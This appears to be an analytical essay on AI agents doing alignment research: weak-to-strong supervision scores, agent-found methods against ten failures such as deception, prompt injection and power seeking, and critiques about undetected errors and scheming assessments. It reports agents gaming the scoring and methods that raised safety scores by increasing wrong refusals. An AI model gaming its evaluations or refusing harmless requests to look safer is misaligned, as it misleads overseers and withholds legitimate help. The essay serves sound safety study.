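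A cleaner experiment would give auditors a tool and measure, on one set of models, how much it helps them name each model's flaw and how much it helps them predict the model's behaviour in new situations. A tool that improved only the naming would be a detector, while one that improved both, for natural flaws too, would have given the auditors some understanding of the model's behaviour. Marks, who supervised Karvonen's study, could use the 2025 model for part of this test. An auditor who understood the model's aim should predict that it will start exploiting a newly announced preference of reward models, even one absent from its training.

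A score based on such predictions would come closer to the powerful new predictions Ngo asks of science than a count of planted flaws would. His main objection would remain, because researchers would still choose the questions, and a new theory might be most useful for questions nobody had thought to ask.

Predicting behaviour also doesn't require knowing its internal cause. People can predict that Gemma will misread the program without knowing anything about its activations. To test an explanation of the mechanism, auditors would have to predict which change to the activations will stop the mistake without changing the rest of the model's answer. They would then have to make that change and compare its effects with those of other changes that disturb the network equally.

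## Alignment research done by AI agents

Once researchers have a score that a computer can calculate, they can let AI agents try to raise it. Anthropic published two studies of this kind in 2026, and in both, the agents scored higher than human researchers. It is less clear what anyone learned from the agents' methods.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

People will struggle to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, because they won't always be able to tell which answers are right. Researchers study this problem on a small scale by using a weak model in place of the human supervisors. The weak model labels a set of examples, making some mistakes, and the researchers train a stronger model on those labels. They hope the stronger model will rely on its earlier training instead of copying the weak model's mistakes.

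They measure success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (result − weak baseline) / (ceiling − weak baseline).

The weak baseline is the teacher's own score, and the ceiling is the score the stronger model reaches when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. If a method produces a student that is right 70% of the time, the method's PGR is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

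Burns and colleagues introduced this measure in 2023. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, later tried several changes to their training method, and only one showed possible signs of helping consistently.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported giving the problem to agents based on Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student 4 billion. The main task was to judge which of two chat answers people prefer. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best result was a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents then reached 0.97 in five more days. The agents ran for a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000 in total. With the invented figures above, the researchers' student would be right 64.6% of the time and the agents' student 79.4%.

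Each agent proposed ideas, trained models, read the training logs and shared its findings and code with the others. The correct labels stayed on a separate server, which received an agent's predictions and returned only the PGR.

The comparison is uneven. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days put in 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. They were tuning existing methods, whereas the agents started with working code for those methods and could also invent new ones. The agents could also ask for a score as often as they liked, so the test data effectively became practice data, as Wen and colleagues admit. Some agents gamed the scoring, and the researchers disqualified the entries they caught.

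People also made important choices for the agents. They picked the problem and the measure, and they gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or changing the weight of different examples. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without such directions quickly settled on similar ideas and reached almost three times the human score, while agents with directions reached more than four times. But the agents did worse when researchers gave them a fixed sequence of steps, because they rushed into full training runs without first trying the idea in a smaller test.

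### Which ideas won, and where they worked

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail. The method that scored 0.97 is not among them.

| Method | Main idea | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| CCS with evolution strategy | gives more weight to labels that agree with a pattern in the student's activations, then rewards confident answers that stay the same when the two options swap places | 0.93 |
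| EM posterior | estimates how often the teacher errs and combines its label with the student's own opinion | 0.78 |
| Overlap density | trains only on the half of the examples whose labels best fit the way the student groups them | 0.75 |
| MDL curriculum | starts with the labels the teacher is surest of, then trains more gently on all of them | 0.68 |
| Epiplexity | makes labels less definite for examples the student fails to learn | 0.62 |

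The EM posterior is a good example because its logic is easy to follow. Suppose that before training, the student gives answer A a 70% chance of being the better one, but the teacher chooses B. If the teacher is right 65% of the time on examples like this, Bayes' theorem gives A a probability of

(0.70 × 0.35) / (0.70 × 0.35 + 0.30 × 0.65) ≈ 0.56.

The method therefore trains the student to slightly favor A, against the teacher's label. It estimates the teacher's error rates without using any correct labels. After training, it repeats the calculation with the improved student's predictions.

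The agents' MDL curriculum is a version of one of the four methods the researchers had tuned, which trains only on labels the teacher was confident about. The curriculum adds a second phase that uses all the labels, and it scored about three times as high as the best result in the human baseline. The second phase may explain the gap, or the agents may have benefited from more tuning and more chances to check their score. The published results don't separate these explanations.

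Wen and colleagues next tested two of the agents' methods on the new tasks of judging whether maths solutions and computer programs were correct. They could adjust the settings but not the methods. The best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, the latter still about double the best human-tuned result. This is good evidence that its original score was not just luck or overfitting. The other method scored 0.75 on maths but made performance worse on code. Wen and colleagues explain that this method relies heavily on the student's judgement before training, which was much weaker for code than for maths.

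Wen and colleagues also report trying the EM posterior, which had scored 0.78, on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's own training systems. The best configuration raised the score by half a point, which was within the noise. This is weak evidence about a different method, which had scored 0.97. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* nevertheless reports the result as the winning method failing in production, and Anthropic's own summary calls the tested method the agents' most effective.

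The calculation above suggests why the EM posterior failed. Wen and colleagues found that the production model's predictions before training were too uncertain to correct many labels. If the student gives A a 52% chance instead of 70%, the same formula gives A about 37%, so the method keeps the teacher's choice of B. The researchers suspect the predictions were uncertain because they made the model answer immediately with a single letter. Letting it reason first might produce more confident predictions, and someone could test whether the method then works.

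### Ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents a wider range of problems. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour and, for each, a small open model that showed it. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, write a short paper describing a method, and train the model for about 30 minutes. The rules banned benchmark data and any training examples written by the agents or by a larger model.

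The score resembles PGR, except that the ceiling is always a perfect result. For each benchmark,

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks. Shares of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, for example, have a geometric mean of (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.34, compared with an ordinary average of 0.47. If any benchmark fails to improve, the score is zero, so an agent can't succeed by raising one and ignoring the rest. Each failure also had a benchmark that the agents never saw. The table gives the best scores that Chen and colleagues report.

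| Behaviour to remove | Gap closed on the optimised benchmarks | What the withheld benchmark tested |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking: exploiting a flawed measure of the goal | 96% | text adventures that reward unethical choices |
| Deception | 82% | new incentives to deceive |
| Prompt injection: obeying instructions hidden in data | 79% | instructions hidden in the output of an agent's tools |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | an unfamiliar family of jailbreaks |
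| Social bias | 60% | stories about people in other occupations |
| Privacy violation | 57% | cases under a different regulation |
| Power seeking | 41% | text adventures the agents had not optimised |
| Hallucination: claims that a source doesn't support | 40% | checking summaries against their sources |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | science questions |
| Sycophancy | 26% | false assumptions and repeated pressure |

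For all ten failures, the method with the highest score also beat the untrained model on the withheld benchmark. For each failure, Chen and colleagues then chose the leading method that did best on that benchmark and tested it in two more ways. They applied it to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the improvement on the withheld benchmark remained. They also used Petri, in which one model invents a scenario and talks to the model under test for one, three or five turns. A judge then rates the worst behaviour from 1 (safest) to 10. The chosen methods beat the untrained models for almost every failure and length of conversation. Petri is the cleaner test, because they had already used the withheld benchmark to choose the methods.

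### How far the scores can be trusted

Anyone who relied on the benchmark scores would have overestimated progress on deception. For two failures, Chen and colleagues used three-turn conversations to audit methods from different places in the ranking.

| Place in the ranking | Audit score, deception | Audit score, prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
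| One tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

On prompt injection, the top method lowered the audit score from 8.7 to 2.1, about 86% of the way to the safest possible score of 1. On deception, the top method went only 28% of the way, although the best methods for both failures had closed about 80% of the gap on their benchmarks. The top-ranked deception method also did not do measurably better in the audit than a mid-ranked one. Goodhart's law predicts this pattern, but Chen and colleagues tested only four methods for each failure and don't regard the pattern as established.

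Optimising for a single benchmark worked much worse. When a team of agents tried to raise only one prompt-injection score, it closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but just 2% on a second, and its score on a third got worse. Three other teams each worked on a different jailbreak benchmark, and their best methods produced almost no average improvement on the tests they had not optimised for. Using several benchmarks therefore seems to have been important to the main result.

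Anthropic reports that the agents improved benchmark scores without degrading the models' other abilities. The check behind this claim was weak. It tested general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions with 200 or 300 questions each, and a method could pass even if a score fell by about 11 points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Although any single fall could be due to chance, chance probably doesn't explain all ten. The safety gain may therefore require accepting a model that follows instructions less well.

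Agents also found methods that raised safety scores but made the model refuse more harmless requests. In a separate week-long experiment, agents tried to reduce ten kinds of unsafe behaviour at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. Their best acceptable method scored 21.6 on a combined safety measure. Another method scored 48.0, but the researchers rejected it because it increased these wrong refusals. Of 73 rejected methods, 69 had this fault. Without the check for wrong refusals, the agents would have appeared to make more than twice as much progress.

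Chen and colleagues also tested whether a weaker Claude model could align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best data, about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap in a Petri audit. The released Opus 4.8 closed 72%. This was a surprisingly good result for so little data, but the audit was no longer an independent test because Sonnet 5 had been optimising for it. Anthropic's claim that the new data was roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure also compares methods with different goals, since the production procedure has to address problems outside the ten failures, such as political bias.

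The researchers acknowledge other limits. They did not test whether the improvements survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which could undo them. Some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, so agents have no score to optimise. Harder failures may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days, in which case an agent could not try hundreds of remedies in a weekend.

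### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours per idea, and the ideas covered seven of the ten failures. For each of the seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, the human ideas closed an average of 20% of the gap, while the agents' best methods averaged 85% over several runs.

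The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero. A person who saw that result could have weakened the training a little and tried again. Chen and colleagues say that they don't treat this as a direct comparison and that researchers at leading laboratories might have done better. The average also hides some good human work. According to Anthropic, the agents' best deception method was only 20% ahead of the best human proposal.

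Cost is a better argument for using agents. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, excluding the training hardware, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours therefore cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for a person to spend eight hours on one idea. A laboratory could get about 150 tested methods from agents for roughly the price of one untested idea from a person, regardless of whose ideas are better.

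In another experiment, Chen and colleagues gave each of 30 teams of agents a human idea to start from and let another 30 teams choose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. This suggests that one more idea from a person adds little to what agents already find by reading, not that human ideas are useless. Every team had read the human research literature, and on sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods used one technique that people had published in 2023.

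### Whether anyone knows why the methods work

Both studies did well by the engineering standard, at least on the models and tests they used. By the knowledge standard, the best result probably comes from an experiment on sycophancy in which Chen and colleagues restricted what the agents could do.

| What the agents could use | Gap closed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training on example answers, public data only | 6.0% |
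| Ordinary training on example answers, any permitted data | 4.5% |
| The same, plus self-distillation | 18.7% |
| Any permitted method | 26.4% |

In self-distillation, a model learns from its own outputs. One version trains the model, when a user is pressing it to agree, to give each next word the same probability it would give without that pressure. Adding this technique produced most of the improvement, and better data without it produced almost none. Much of the rest seems to have come from activation steering, which the agents used to push a copy of the model away from sycophancy before using that copy as the teacher.

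The experiment resembles Durand and Lesley's propeller tests, in which engineers changed one feature at a time and recorded the effect. The results would help someone decide what to try next. But each row of the table comes from one run on one small model, and the experiment does not explain why matching probabilities works so much better than copying answers. Chen and colleagues traced the source of the gain by testing one feature at a time only for sycophancy.

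The agents' short papers contain explanations. For deception, the best agent and the best human researcher proposed nearly the same diagnosis, that the model knows the fact and pressure changes only what it reports. The human proposal cited an earlier experiment on the same model, in which copying activations from a plain prompt into a prompt that applied pressure raised the rate at which the model resisted the pressure from 49% to 86%. The experiment is evidence for the diagnosis because it intervened on the supposed cause.

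The agent added pairs of training examples that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. It reasoned that this would force the model to respond to whether the statement was true. The method scored well, but the score doesn't show that the model learned this. The pairs might have contributed nothing, or the model might have learned to contradict statements that sound unusual. Researchers could check the first possibility by retraining the model without the pairs, and the second by testing the model on true statements that sound false. The agents had to write their papers before seeing any results, so they couldn't invent a reason afterwards, but a method can still succeed for a different reason from the one its inventor gave.

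Wen and colleagues learned something more general when two of the agents' methods failed, one on code and one in production. In both cases, the student's judgement before training was weak. Other researchers could measure that judgement on a new task and predict whether such a method will help before training the student. If the prediction held, it would add a little to what researchers know about when students can correct their teachers.

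A method could also score well for a misleading reason. The method that scored 0.93 rewards a student for confident answers that don't change when the two options swap places. An accurate student would behave this way, but so would one that always preferred the longer answer. The reward worked on these data, where the researchers could check it against correct labels. If people could not judge the student's answers, they would have no such labels and could not calculate the ceiling or the PGR. They would then need some other reason to believe that the method still worked.

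### Results that people cannot follow

For now, Wen and colleagues can understand what their agents propose, though they find some of the ideas strange, particularly overlap density. Part of that idea is to favour examples on which the teacher is about 89% sure over those on which it is completely sure, because the agent reasoned that total confidence may come from a misleading shortcut. A person might not have thought of this but can follow it. The researchers say that checking the agents' ideas takes far less time than inventing them would.

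The researchers don't expect this to last. They think agents rewarded only for results will eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify, at which point "science is no longer about understanding but merely hill-climbing". Anthropic calls this possibility "alien science". A valid result of this kind could still be useful, as aspirin was for decades before anyone knew how it worked. But doctors could see whether aspirin relieved pain, whereas people supervising a more capable AI system may not be able to tell whether a method has made it honest.

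The August study gives mixed evidence about whether this is already happening. The agents' methods became more complicated over time for all ten failures, but more complicated methods did not generally score higher than simpler ones from the same stage of a run. In the April study, complexity rose at first and then roughly leveled off while PGR kept improving. So far, agents have not needed increasingly complicated methods to make progress.

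Wen and colleagues suggest training agents to make their work easier to read. This might help, but it could also teach agents to write explanations that convince readers whether or not they are true.

### Errors that survive review

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute discuss that problem as part of a larger argument in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, published in May 2026, between Anthropic's two studies. They consider a plan in which each generation of agents does much of the research on whether the next generation is safe. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is pursuing a hidden objective. They argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work.

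Research tasks can be crisp or fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has a clear test of success. On a fuzzy task, such as deciding how much an honesty test on today's model shows about a more capable one, experts may reasonably disagree about whether an answer is good. People may make systematic mistakes on fuzzy tasks, and agents trained on their judgements can learn the same mistakes.

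Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' errors to be harder to catch than those of human researchers. In a hypothetical example, an agent's drafts contain ten errors that reviewers catch 90% of the time and ten that they catch 10% of the time. After review, one of the easy-to-catch errors remains, along with nine of the hard-to-catch ones. If training then discourages whatever the reviewers objected to, the agent will learn to avoid the easy-to-catch errors much faster. Its later drafts will look far more careful but still contain most of the hard-to-catch errors.

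Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", a name from which the model being tested could infer the test's purpose. Agents can also produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry.

People can combine results wrongly even if each one is sound. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is scheming, and ten papers all report no sign of it. Each paper's test would miss a scheming model half the time and would never flag a model that isn't scheming. If the tests' errors are independent, the chance that all ten would miss a scheming model is 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000, and the probability that this model is scheming falls to about 1 in 9,000.

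Now suppose that all ten papers rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 20% chance that the theory fails for a scheming model in a way that makes every paper miss it. Each paper could still have the same 50% error rate, but the probability that the model is scheming would now be at least

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2.2%,

or about 1 in 46. The assessment that assumed independence would be wrong by a factor of about 200. Engineers make the same mistake when they assume that two control units will fail independently although both contain the same design fault.

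Agents add to this problem because many share the same weights and training data. In Anthropic's August study, Claude models proposed the methods, checked the code for broken rules, conducted the audits and judged the results, so a weakness they shared could have affected the findings. There is no evidence that one did, but using another company's models for some of these jobs would make a shared weakness less likely.

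Scientists usually correct their errors through further research. Physicists, for example, believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment researchers can rely on this, because a laboratory could deploy a dangerous model before anyone found the mistake.

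### The case for automating what can be scored

Chen and colleagues reply that their agents did a safer kind of research because a benchmark, not a fallible person, determined whether a remedy worked. The benchmarks did show whether a score rose, but a person still had to decide that they measured deception, and the audit suggests that they measured only part of it. The withheld benchmarks and the audit were useful because they gave the researchers chances to discover this.

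One critic thinks Bowkis and colleagues overestimate the danger of overconfidence. The critic argues that people already place less trust in work they did not supervise, so they will discount research by agents too. The main harm would then be lost productivity, because a million papers by agents might persuade people only as much as a few thousand by humans. This argument is plausible if people discount the whole body of work, but it fails if they discount each paper separately and still treat the papers as independent. If each of 100 papers had a 90% chance of missing a scheming model, people who assumed independence would put the chance that all of them missed it at about 1 in 38,000.

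Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful about experimental work. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he writes that much of it looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. A commenter on the essay objected that people making AI more capable can check their progress against something objective, such as revenue, and can recover from failure, while alignment researchers have to rely on human judgement in the end and may not get another try.

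Checking whether a model obeys fewer hidden instructions is much easier than checking whether it has a hidden aim. Wen and colleagues argue for automation mainly on tasks whose results are easy to check. They have more promising ideas than people to test them, and working on well-defined problems leaves researchers less time for vaguer questions that need human judgement. Agents also record their failed attempts, which human researchers seldom publish, so the next team can avoid repeating them. Wen and colleagues hope that better methods of learning from a weak teacher could eventually help train agents for less clearly defined tasks too.

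If agents can raise their score on almost any metric, the hard part becomes choosing the metric. Wen and colleagues therefore expect researchers to spend more time designing evaluations. This again raises the question of whether a field can choose good metrics in advance, on which Marks and Ngo disagree. Bowkis and colleagues point out that people still write the metrics. If agents start to write them, an unnoticed flaw in a metric could affect every study that uses it.

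Researchers can measure some of these risks now. Bowkis and colleagues propose hiding errors in research papers and counting how many of them reviewers find with the help of agents. They also suggest giving agents the early notes from finished projects whose results are too recent to be in the agents' training data, then comparing the agents' conclusions with what the human researchers found. The second experiment would be slower, but it would reveal mistakes that the agents make on their own, which may be harder to notice than planted errors.
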